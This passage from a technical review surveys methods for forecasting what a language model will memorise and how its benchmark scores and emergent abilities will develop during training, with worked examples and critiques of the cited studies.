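The 2023 memorization study advised developers to put sensitive texts first so that they could test an early checkpoint on them. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* also favors early placement, but because this gives the model longer to forget the texts. Suppose a patient's record appears only once, at the start of training. In a checkpoint saved soon afterwards, the model's memory of the record is near its strongest. If the model can't reproduce the record then, it is unlikely to do so later unless similar texts make the record easier to guess. If it can, the memory may well fade before training ends, so the early test result could be a false alarm.

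When a text has copies throughout the training data, an early checkpoint that hasn't memorized it is much weaker evidence that the final model won't, because each later copy strengthens the memory again. Developers who want to place a text early in training to get advance warning of memorization should therefore remove its other copies first.

Leybzon tentatively recommends keeping the most sensitive data away from both the beginning and the end of training, because texts that a model memorizes early tend to stay memorized. But a model may reproduce a text early because the text is easy to guess, rather than because the developer placed it early. Leybzon lists the lack of randomized experiments as a limitation, and the randomized insertions into OLMo 2 are evidence against this recommendation, at least for the last stage of pretraining.

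### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorized texts into three kinds. A model *recites* a text that has more than five copies in the training data, such as a software license. It *reconstructs* a text that follows a simple template, such as a list of consecutive numbers, which it could often produce without having trained on that exact text. It *recollects* a text that is neither common nor templated. Most memorized texts are recited, at every model size and at every checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model.

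Recollection is the hardest kind to explain. Many recollected passages are legal or liturgical, so the researchers tested whether they were common texts that had been split into tokens differently. Having more copies in another tokenization did not make a text more likely to be memorized, so the researchers rejected this explanation.

Eichin and colleagues found a reason why recited texts, unlike recollected ones, need repetition. At each checkpoint, they compared the direction of weight change that would lower the loss on a text with the direction in which training on other data was pushing the weights. For recited texts in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, other data pushed the weights the opposite way, so the model kept losing the texts and needed new copies to relearn them. For recollected texts, the effect of other data was close to neutral.

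Each kind therefore seems to call for a different predictor. For recitation, the number of copies the model has yet to see should matter most. For reconstruction, a developer could test a checkpoint on made-up examples of the same template, since the model needs only the pattern. A recollected text has few copies and no template, so a forecaster needs to measure how the model responds to the text itself. The 2023 study counts all three kinds together, so its recall of 50 percent may be wrong for each of them.

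### Predicting from the text

The simplest alternative to testing a checkpoint is to look for features that memorized texts share. In *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) trained a separate network to predict which tokens the finished Pythia models would reproduce. It recognized unmemorized text more easily than memorized text, and it did better for larger models. They also noticed that word frequency tends to rise at the start of a memorized continuation and fall at the start of an unmemorized one. But their network learned from the finished models' output, so to forecast a new run, it would have to work on a model other than the one it learned from.

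In fine-tuning, Borkar and colleagues showed that such a classifier can work on new texts and on other models. They fine-tuned Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on six collections, usually with one pass over a million sequences. They labeled a sequence memorized if the fine-tuned model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50. They excluded sequences that the base model could already reproduce, since fine-tuning had not caused those. The classifier learned from these labels and from six measurements made before fine-tuning:

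- how far a standard compression program can shrink the text;
- how surprising the text is to the base model on average, and how unevenly that surprise is spread over the tokens;
- how strongly the text pulls on the base model's weights, and how far its loss falls, in absolute and relative terms, after a single training step on that text alone.

The next table shows how well these measurements work for Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model with near-duplicates removed. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random memorized text above a random unmemorized one, so guessing scores 0.5.

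| Collection | Share memorized | Compression only | Surprise only | Weight pull and one-step learning only | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
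| Company emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

Compression is by far the weakest measurement, and the only one that uses the text alone rather than a particular model's response to it. Text alone does much better when duplicates are left in the data and the number of copies is added as a measurement, reaching an AUC of about 0.95 on chatbot conversations.

The model often learns memorized texts quickly. In the web text, books, mathematics and code, between 39 and 78 percent of memorized texts had a larger one-step fall in loss than three-quarters of the texts with a similar starting loss. In chatbot conversations only about a quarter did, which may be why memorization is harder to predict there.

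However, the model does not memorize every text it learns quickly. Borkar and colleagues also compared memorized and unmemorized texts that were equally easy for the model to learn. Among the mathematical texts it learned quickly, the eight-token phrases in a typical memorized text recurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for a typical unmemorized text. Repetition matters here too, even after near-duplicate sequences are removed.

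A predictor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when memorization is rare. In the web text, about 6 percent of the sequences ranked in the riskiest 0.1 percent were memorized. That is about 380 times the base rate, but deleting that group would remove about 16 sequences that weren't memorized for each one that was.

When the researchers removed the riskiest 10 percent of texts and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model again, the share of code it memorized fell from 3.72 to 1.87 percent, and the share of chatbot conversations fell from 4.87 to 2.90 percent. The model memorized almost no mathematical pages and no web text or books. Removing a random 10 percent had little effect. Deleting the flagged texts did little harm to the model's performance. It raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 1.6 percent on new text from the same source and changed accuracy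 on five standard tests by at most 1.7 points.

The classifier also transfers well. When it was trained on one collection and tested on another with the same Pythia model, its AUC was between 0.907 and 0.998, except on chatbot conversations, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. Its average AUC was 0.924 across model families and 0.964 within a family.

Transfer from small models to large ones matters most for saving compute. A classifier that learned from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted what the 14-billion-parameter version would memorize with an AUC of 0.965 for web text, 0.909 for code and 0.734 for chatbot conversations. As the Pythia comparison showed, a small model's list of memorized texts misses most of what a large model memorizes. The classifier does better because it learns what memorized texts have in common, so it can identify texts that the large model will memorize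 even if the small one didn't.

Earlier methods for predicting memorization during fine-tuning require the developer to partly train the target model. As Borkar and colleagues describe these methods, Dentan and colleagues (2025) predict memorization in models that sort texts into categories, but only after fine-tuning has cut the median loss by 95 percent. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) check whether a model reproduces short runs of words while it learns to follow instructions, and use that as a signal to stop training. Partial training lets the developer measure the actual run, but the developer can't remove risky texts before the model has trained on them.

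### The nearest equivalent in pretraining

Borkar and colleagues' results all concern fine-tuning. Pretraining has no base model to measure at the start, and it lasts far longer, so the model has more time to forget a text or train on more copies of it.

The closest equivalent is the classifier Eichin and colleagues built for Pythia, which also measures how a model responds to a text. They add the text to a training batch and calculate the update that would result, so the model doesn't need to have trained on the text already. In principle, this avoids the 2023 study's limit to texts from the first part of the run. On the one-billion-parameter model, the classifier was 67 to 69 percent accurate by step 256, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 96.1 percent by step 40,000, 28 percent of the way through.

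The small sample behind these figures excluded code and repetitive templates. The measurements take too much compute to run on a whole training set, so Eichin and colleagues suggest building lighter versions from gradients that training already produces. A developer worried about a few thousand medical records could run the full measurements at a single checkpoint, but would first need to know how the classifier performs on such records, since the researchers tested it mostly on ordinary English prose.

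## Extending the curve: forecasting test scores that have begun to move

A test score averages over many questions, so during training it usually changes more smoothly than a model's ability to recite any one text. Developers can therefore try to predict the final score by testing several early checkpoints, fitting a curve to their scores, and extending it to the end of the run. The scores must already have risen above chance, because it's impossible to tell from a flat curve when it will start to rise.

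### Two common curves

Some researchers plot test results against the pretraining loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* reports that the error rate, averaged over many tests, follows an exponential curve:

error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. The error rate is near ε when the loss is very high, and it drops more and more steeply as the loss falls. To make a forecast, a developer predicts the final loss from the planned compute, then uses the curve to convert that loss into an error rate.

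Others skip the loss and plot accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Within one run, steps can stand in for compute, so the developer already knows where on the axis the run will end. The usual shape is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

accuracy = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of compute, g is the score from guessing, u is the ceiling, m is the midpoint of the climb and s sets its steepness. The sigmoid's ceiling is hard to estimate from early scores. On a four-option test, curves that will level off at 60 percent and 90 percent can look nearly identical while accuracy is around 30 percent.

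### How many tests follow a smooth curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually examined the 46 tests from the study that proposed the exponential curve. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, accuracy changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely, showed no trend or fell as the loss improved. Averaging over many tests can hide these irregularities.

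Lourie and colleagues arrived at the 39 percent by judging how closely the results of separately trained models fit a curve once all the results were in. They did not fit the early results and predict the later ones, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts. A test's scores can fit a curve well overall and still be hard to predict from the early results, and a sigmoid might fit scores that jump suddenly.

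They also compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and showed three whose curves differed considerably between the two groups' results. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one set of results but changed direction in the other, where the questions had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The early part of a single run can also cover too narrow a range to show a trend.

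A forecast within one run has an advantage over these comparisons because the training data often stay the same throughout, although some developers switch to better data near the end. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's architecture and size change.

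Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic about test scores, provided that the forecaster leaves out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a direct curve from compute to accuracy:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to the smaller training budgets and used it to predict results for budgets up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, which they attribute to the errors of the two steps compounding.

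Their results also show that a close fit to early data is weak evidence of a good forecast. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, one of the two-step curves fitted the smaller models better than a direct curve did but predicted the larger ones badly. The researchers fitted the direct curve only to scores at least five points above chance, because noise in lower scores disturbed the fit. All of these predictions go from small models to large ones, so they don't test how well the same curve would work within a single training run.

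### Scoring a checkpoint on an expert's solution

The loss on general web text has no particular connection to any one test, and a test score can be noisy. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a quantity that is both smooth and specific to the test. Their idea is that a model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps when it processes a correct solution. The method works as follows:

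1. For each test question, the researchers obtain a worked solution from a person or a stronger model. They don't remove solutions that reach a wrong answer, because real experts also make mistakes.
2. They run the question and the solution through the checkpoint in a single pass. The checkpoint generates no text of its own. At each position it assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and the researchers compare these with the token the expert wrote.
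3. They calculate ten statistics at each position. These include the loss, the rank of the expert's token, whether that token was among the one, two, three or five most probable, and how widely the checkpoint spread its probabilities.
4. They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens of the solution in eight different ways. Some of the averages give more weight to rare tokens, for instance, or to positions where the checkpoint was uncertain.

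Pairing each of ten statistics with each of eight ways of averaging gives 80 proxy metrics. The weighting can change the score a lot. Suppose a solution has four tokens, and the checkpoint ranks the expert's token first at every position except the third. The unweighted average is 0.75. If the last two tokens are rare and so get more weight, with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.1/2.0, or 0.55.

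With 80 candidates, some metric would probably match the final result by luck. To avoid choosing it with hindsight, Patel and colleagues use an inner split. They fit a curve for each metric to the first half of the early checkpoints, extrapolate it to the second half, and pick the metric with the smallest error. Then they refit that metric's curve to all the early checkpoints. The curve is a power law:

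f(t) = a − b · t^(−c)

Here t is the training step, a is the level the metric approaches, b sets how far below that level it starts, and c sets how quickly it closes the gap.

An invented example shows how the fit works. A metric stands at 0.30 at step 10,000, at 0.50 at step 40,000 and at 0.60 at step 160,000. Each interval is a fourfold increase in steps, and the gain halves from 0.20 to 0.10. On this curve, gains shrink by a factor of 4^(−c) with every fourfold increase, so c is 0.5. The gains still to come are 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.10, so a is 0.70. With t counted in units of 10,000 steps, b is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40. At 2.56 million steps, 16 times as far as the last measurement, the forecast is

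0.70 − 0.40 / √256 = 0.675

Now suppose the last measurement had been 0.61. The gains would then shrink by a factor of 0.55 rather than 0.5, and the forecast would be 0.704. An error of 0.01 in one measurement shifts the forecast by almost 0.03, which is why forecasters want a quantity with little noise.

Patel and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, using six hard reasoning tests that include competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They fitted the curves to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicted the metrics at step 1.3 million, nearly four times the compute. The average error was 3 percent of a metric's range during training. In post-training, where they predicted ahead by nearly a factor of two, the average error was 3.8 percent.

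### From the metric to the test score

Developers want to know the accuracy, so the metric is useful only if they can predict accuracy from it. Patel and colleagues checked this on ten multiple-choice tests, again with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For each test they fitted three curves to the checkpoints up to step 80,000, less than 6 percent of the way through the run, and compared each curve's prediction with the actual accuracy at step 1.4 million. The first curve relates accuracy to the chosen proxy metric, the second is the exponential in the loss, and the third is a sigmoid in the logarithm of steps, a form they take from a 2024 paper by David Owen. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

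| Test | Proxy metric | Loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy (easier science questions) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
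| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The mean error is 2.4 points for the proxy, 5.9 for the loss and 5.5 for compute. The proxy gives the best prediction on only five of the ten tests, and its lower average comes mainly from avoiding very large errors. Its largest error is 6.9 points, compared with 13.1 for the loss and 12.9 for compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but two of them missed the later score by about ten points.

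However, this is not a full forecast, because reading the final accuracy off the proxy's curve requires the proxy's value at step 1.4 million. The researchers appear to have measured that value on the finished model, since they don't describe forecasting it and their plots show accuracy against the proxy. The loss curve likewise requires the loss at that step. Only the compute curve requires no measurement from the late checkpoint, and its average error is 5.5 points.

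The early curve therefore predicts accuracy to within 2.4 points on average when given the final value of the proxy. This is good evidence that the relationship between the proxy and accuracy stays fairly stable while compute grows about 18-fold. But getting that final value requires the finished model, and a developer who has the finished model can usually just run the test. The prediction would save work on tests that are expensive to run, such as those graded by human experts, but none of these ten tests is of that kind.

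A developer at step 80,000 would have to forecast the proxy and then convert it into accuracy. Patel and colleagues evaluated the forecast and the conversion on different sets of tests and with different leads, so the combined error is unknown. It is probably more than 2.4 points, because errors compounded in Krajewski and colleagues' two-step predictions. If accuracy rises by 1.5 points for every 0.01 rise in the proxy, the 0.03 error in the invented example becomes an accuracy error of more than four points.

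The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one model and the accuracy results cover only multiple-choice tests, not open-ended writing, long documents or tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The metric selected on the inner split differed for each of the ten tests, although nine of the ten metrics measure how often the expert's token was among the checkpoint's top few. Patel and colleagues say that the best metric may depend on how much of the run they fit and where they split it, and that they did not examine this systematically. Their comparison also omits the trivial forecast that accuracy will stay where it was at step 80,000.

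### Probes that make testing cheaper

Testing checkpoints on questions that require written answers takes much longer than a multiple-choice test, because the model has to generate every answer token by token. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, instead used a probe, a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. The probe uses a checkpoint's activity as it processes a question to estimate the probability that the checkpoint would answer correctly, so the checkpoint doesn't have to generate the answer.

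Liu and colleagues had one pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 answer each training question eight times, and trained the probe to predict the share of those answers that were correct. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to later checkpoints on six benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and programming.

The probe's AUC measures how well it separates questions the checkpoint usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one, and it never fell below 0.73 in between. On the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, the AUC of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2.6 million. Estimates based on the loss alone reached only 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

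The early probe needs a checkpoint's internal activity to estimate how well that checkpoint will perform. It reduces the compute needed to measure performance, but it doesn't forecast the performance of future checkpoints, though Liu and colleagues describe it that way. At step 200,000, a developer doesn't yet have the last checkpoint's activity to give the probe.

The AUC is also limited because it measures only whether the probe puts questions in the right order. A probe can do that and still get the overall score wrong, which is a problem when forecasting test scores. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its average score fell from 49.8 to 29.2 percent, but the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6 to 45.6 percent. The AUC hardly changed, going from 0.789 to 0.760.

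The probe still saves considerable time. Evaluating a checkpoint took about 47 minutes when the model generated its answers and three minutes with the probe, once the developer had trained it. For a post-trained model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the probe was about 230 times faster. Faster tests let a developer measure more checkpoints, and a curve fitted to many points is less affected by random errors in any one of them. But more points don't correct a bias that affects every reading, such as the probe's tendency to underestimate damage.

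### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) forecast a training run's later test accuracy from its earlier checkpoints. They trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecast instead of choosing a formula. Its training data came from 144 published runs with scores on 66 tests. For a new run, NeuNeu receives the accuracy scores so far, the compute used between those scores, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of text. It predicts accuracy at any later point, with a range of uncertainty.

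The researchers gave the forecasting model the first 20 percent of each run it had not trained on and compared its predictions with the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves that predict scores from the loss had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the actual loss at every later checkpoint. The forecasting model's advantage was largest on unfamiliar models, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On these models, the logistic curves' error was about four times as high as on runs similar to those they were fitted to.

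NeuNeu's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. The ranges meant to contain the true accuracy 80 percent of the time contained it 77.6 percent of the time. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of the 66 tests from its training data, NeuNeu still predicted them better than logistic curves fitted to those same tests.

The 1.99-point error is an average over all the remaining checkpoints, including those just after the 20 percent mark, so it doesn't measure the error at the end of a run. The logistic curves did not use the new run's early scores, so some of NeuNeu's lead over them may come simply from having the run's latest score. A baseline that repeats that score would have shown how much, but Hu and colleagues instead compared NeuNeu with the average accuracy in other runs. They found that about 90 percent of the improvement over the logistic curves remained when the network received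 only past accuracy and no losses.

Accuracy also varied between tests, with an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on MMLU and 5.3 on BoolQ. In all 66 tests, the model chooses among given answers, so the results for NeuNeu, like those for the proxy metrics, don't cover tests in which the model writes its own answer.

For some decisions, a developer only needs to know which of two runs will end up better. Given the first fifth of training, NeuNeu correctly predicted the better run 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

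A later benchmark does include the missing baseline, though for training curves instead of test scores. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They showed forecasters the first 20 percent of each and scored them against the assumption that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

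A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last value has a skill of 0. LC-PFN, a network trained on artificial learning curves, was the best conventional method on the loss curves of pretraining runs, with a skill of 0.66. Claude Opus 5, a language model that also received the run's settings, description and code, reached 0.70. Both did worse on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where LC-PFN scored at most 0.13 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43.

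The language models had a larger advantage when a run was about to change. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were told about the change and correctly named the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46 percent of pairs. The developer who wrote the code would know about the change, but it could not be predicted from the curve alone.

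Failures were much harder to foresee. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. When only 2 percent of the planned run remained before a failure, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73 percent of the time. With 10 percent remaining, they did so 61 to 67 percent of the time. LC-PFN did no better than chance. With false alarms on one in five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41 percent of the failures.

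## Fine-tuning early checkpoints to forecast abilities not yet visible

Curve fitting can't forecast an ability while every checkpoint still scores at chance, so developers need another method. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It concludes that extrapolating from the smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

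### Whether the metric causes the jump

Many of these jumps may come from the way researchers score answers, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only if all L of its tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Accuracy goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. On a test with 30 questions, an accuracy of 3 percent often shows up as zero.

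The researchers tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped suddenly as the models got larger, but the number of token corrections needed per answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of others' claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match or picking the right option.

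Their finding of possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 metrics is weaker, because they required the total change in score to be more than 100 times the typical difference between neighboring models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls that threshold notably stringent.

Scores on some tests still jump under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) scored checkpoints on MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval by the probability they gave to the correct option. That probability stayed at the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The researchers also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the loss reached 2.2, but only to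 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent. A model can approach 0.75 without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later study also led by Schaeffer, helps explain why multiple-choice tests behave this way. The score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, if the probability of the right answer doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 but that of a wrong answer rises from 0.03 to 0.09, the model switches to the wrong answer even though the right one has become more probable. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer rose steadily with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. When the researchers measured it relative to the other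 options, that was true of only about 40 percent. Using the Brier score did not restore the trend.

The metric therefore explains much of the suddenness on tasks with long exact answers, but it doesn't explain MMLU well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. Forecasters can make progress without settling the dispute, because the all-or-nothing score is often what matters. A program either passes its tests or fails, so a smooth proxy metric helps only if the forecaster can use it to predict when programs will start to pass.

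### Counting rare successes

On tasks where guessing scores zero, such as programming, a developer can look for an ability by letting a weak model try many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call their version of this PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model keeps generating answers to a question until r of them are correct, with r usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the method can detect success rates as low as one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

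They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. If the loss on each token of the answer follows a power law in the number of parameters N, the success rate should be

success rate = exp(−c · N^(−α))

so log(−log(success rate)) should fall on a straight line when plotted against log N. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each question. Where a small model never succeeded, they used its loss on the correct answer to fill the gap.

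On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent. That relative error of 0.05 percent was the smallest of four. The others were 1.7 percent on questions about dates, 2.9 percent on HumanEval with a second series of models, and 19 percent on guessing films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short. The models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

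PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guesses succeed too often and hide small improvements. It can also fail on very hard tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks that required the model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success grew faster than the formula allows. The researchers could fit a more complicated curve to those results afterwards, but had not predicted them.

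### Moving the emergence point

Fine-tuning is another way to measure a model that scores at chance, and it also works on multiple-choice tests. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first tested the checkpoints with few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples and leave the weights unchanged. They then fine-tuned copies on the task itself and tested those copies.

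The fine-tuned copies' scores, like those of the prompted models, were flat at first and then rose. But the rise began at a higher pretraining loss, which means in a weaker model. Fine-tuning on more examples made the rise begin in even weaker models.

They describe the flat stretch and the rise with a bent line:

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss and B is the score at chance. E is the emergence point, the loss at which the line bends, and A is how fast the score rises as loss falls below E. If E is 2.28, B is 25 percent and A is 60 percentage points per unit of loss, a checkpoint with a loss of 2.40 scores 25 percent, and one with a loss of 2.08 scores 25 + 60 × 0.20, or 37 percent.

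A second formula, which they call an emergence law, describes how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C come from the data. To make a forecast, the researchers:

1. fine-tune copies of several early checkpoints on different amounts of data and test each copy;
2. fit both formulas together, giving more weight to the copies fine-tuned on the least data;
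3. set D to the number of solved examples in a few-shot prompt, usually five to seven, and calculate E.

The result is the loss at which the ability should appear without any fine-tuning.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A run has reached a loss of 1.95, and every checkpoint scores at chance when prompted. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, the rise begins at a loss of 2.65. With 1,000 examples it begins at 2.28, and with 100 at 2.01. Using natural logarithms, these points fit k = 0.01, α = 2 and C = 1.80. For a prompt with five examples, log D is 1.61, so

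E(5) = 0.01 × 1.61² + 1.80 ≈ 1.83

The forecast is that the model will start to do better than chance when its loss falls from 1.95 to 1.83.

This forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because it extrapolates from 100 examples down to five. A straight line in log D through the two smallest datasets would put the emergence point at 1.67 instead. The smallest datasets that still show a rise are therefore the most valuable. When Snell and colleagues left out the two smallest fine-tuning sets for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the error grew from 0.06 to 0.63. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, leaving out even the three smallest did not make the forecast worse.

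### How accurate the forecasts were

Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or very near chance on all four tests throughout its training. They compared the forecast with the emergence point they found after adding the prompted results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of that point (nats are the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms).

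They then left out the latest checkpoints one at a time to see how far ahead the method works. The table gives the errors in nats.

| Training tokens at the last checkpoint used | MMLU | GSM8K | CoLA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion (the full run) | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 839 billion | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.985 |
| 629 billion | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| 419 billion | 0.664 | 0.110 | 2.217 | 0.616 |
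| 210 billion | 2.308 | 0.044 | 1.039 | 0.581 |
| Longest successful lead, in compute | 4.3× | 3.9× | 2.3× | 1.9× |

All four forecasts from the full run succeeded, but only 6 of the 16 from shorter stretches did. The lead compares the training compute of the last checkpoint used with that of the earliest checkpoint that had the ability. On CommonsenseQA, leaving out a single checkpoint made the forecast fail.

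The GSM8K forecast failed at 419 billion tokens, between two successes. Snell and colleagues attribute this to noise and note that the forecast only just missed the threshold. But the small model's last three checkpoints had technically already passed the emergence point on GSM8K, although their accuracy was below 3 percent. The failed forecast leaves out exactly those three checkpoints, and the forecast in the next row, which gives the 3.9-fold lead, also leaves out a fourth.

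An error of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues estimate from Meta's published training curves that the LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters differ in loss by 0.1, so a forecast in that family could count as a success and still be off by a factor of 2.6 in model size. The researchers compared their formula only with variants of itself, so their results don't show how often the trivial forecast that an ability will appear right after the last checkpoint also lands within 0.1 nats.

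The forecasts' uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The range meant to contain the true emergence point 90 percent of the time missed it on two of the four tests. The ability appeared later than the range allowed on MMLU and earlier on CoLA. For a developer preparing for a dangerous ability, it is worse if the ability appears earlier than predicted.

They also fine-tuned three LLaMA 2 models to forecast performance on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion under a second estimate of the uncertainty. Testing this would require a larger model trained on the same private data, so the forecast shows only that fine-tuning also moves the emergence point on a harder task.

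The method takes many fine-tuning runs. For MMLU alone, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each of six checkpoints on 13 sets of data, a total of 78 runs, not counting those they used to choose the settings. In some cases, three well-spaced checkpoints gave forecasts that were almost as good.

### From a larger model to a later checkpoint

These results are mainly forecasts from one model size to another. The 3-billion-parameter model never gained the abilities in question, apart from the first traces of ability on GSM8K, and the researchers checked their forecasts on larger models. A developer midway through a single run would calculate the emergence point in the same way, forecast the run's final loss, and compare the two. In the invented example, a run forecast to end at a loss of 1.75 should gain the ability, while one forecast to end at 1.90 should not.

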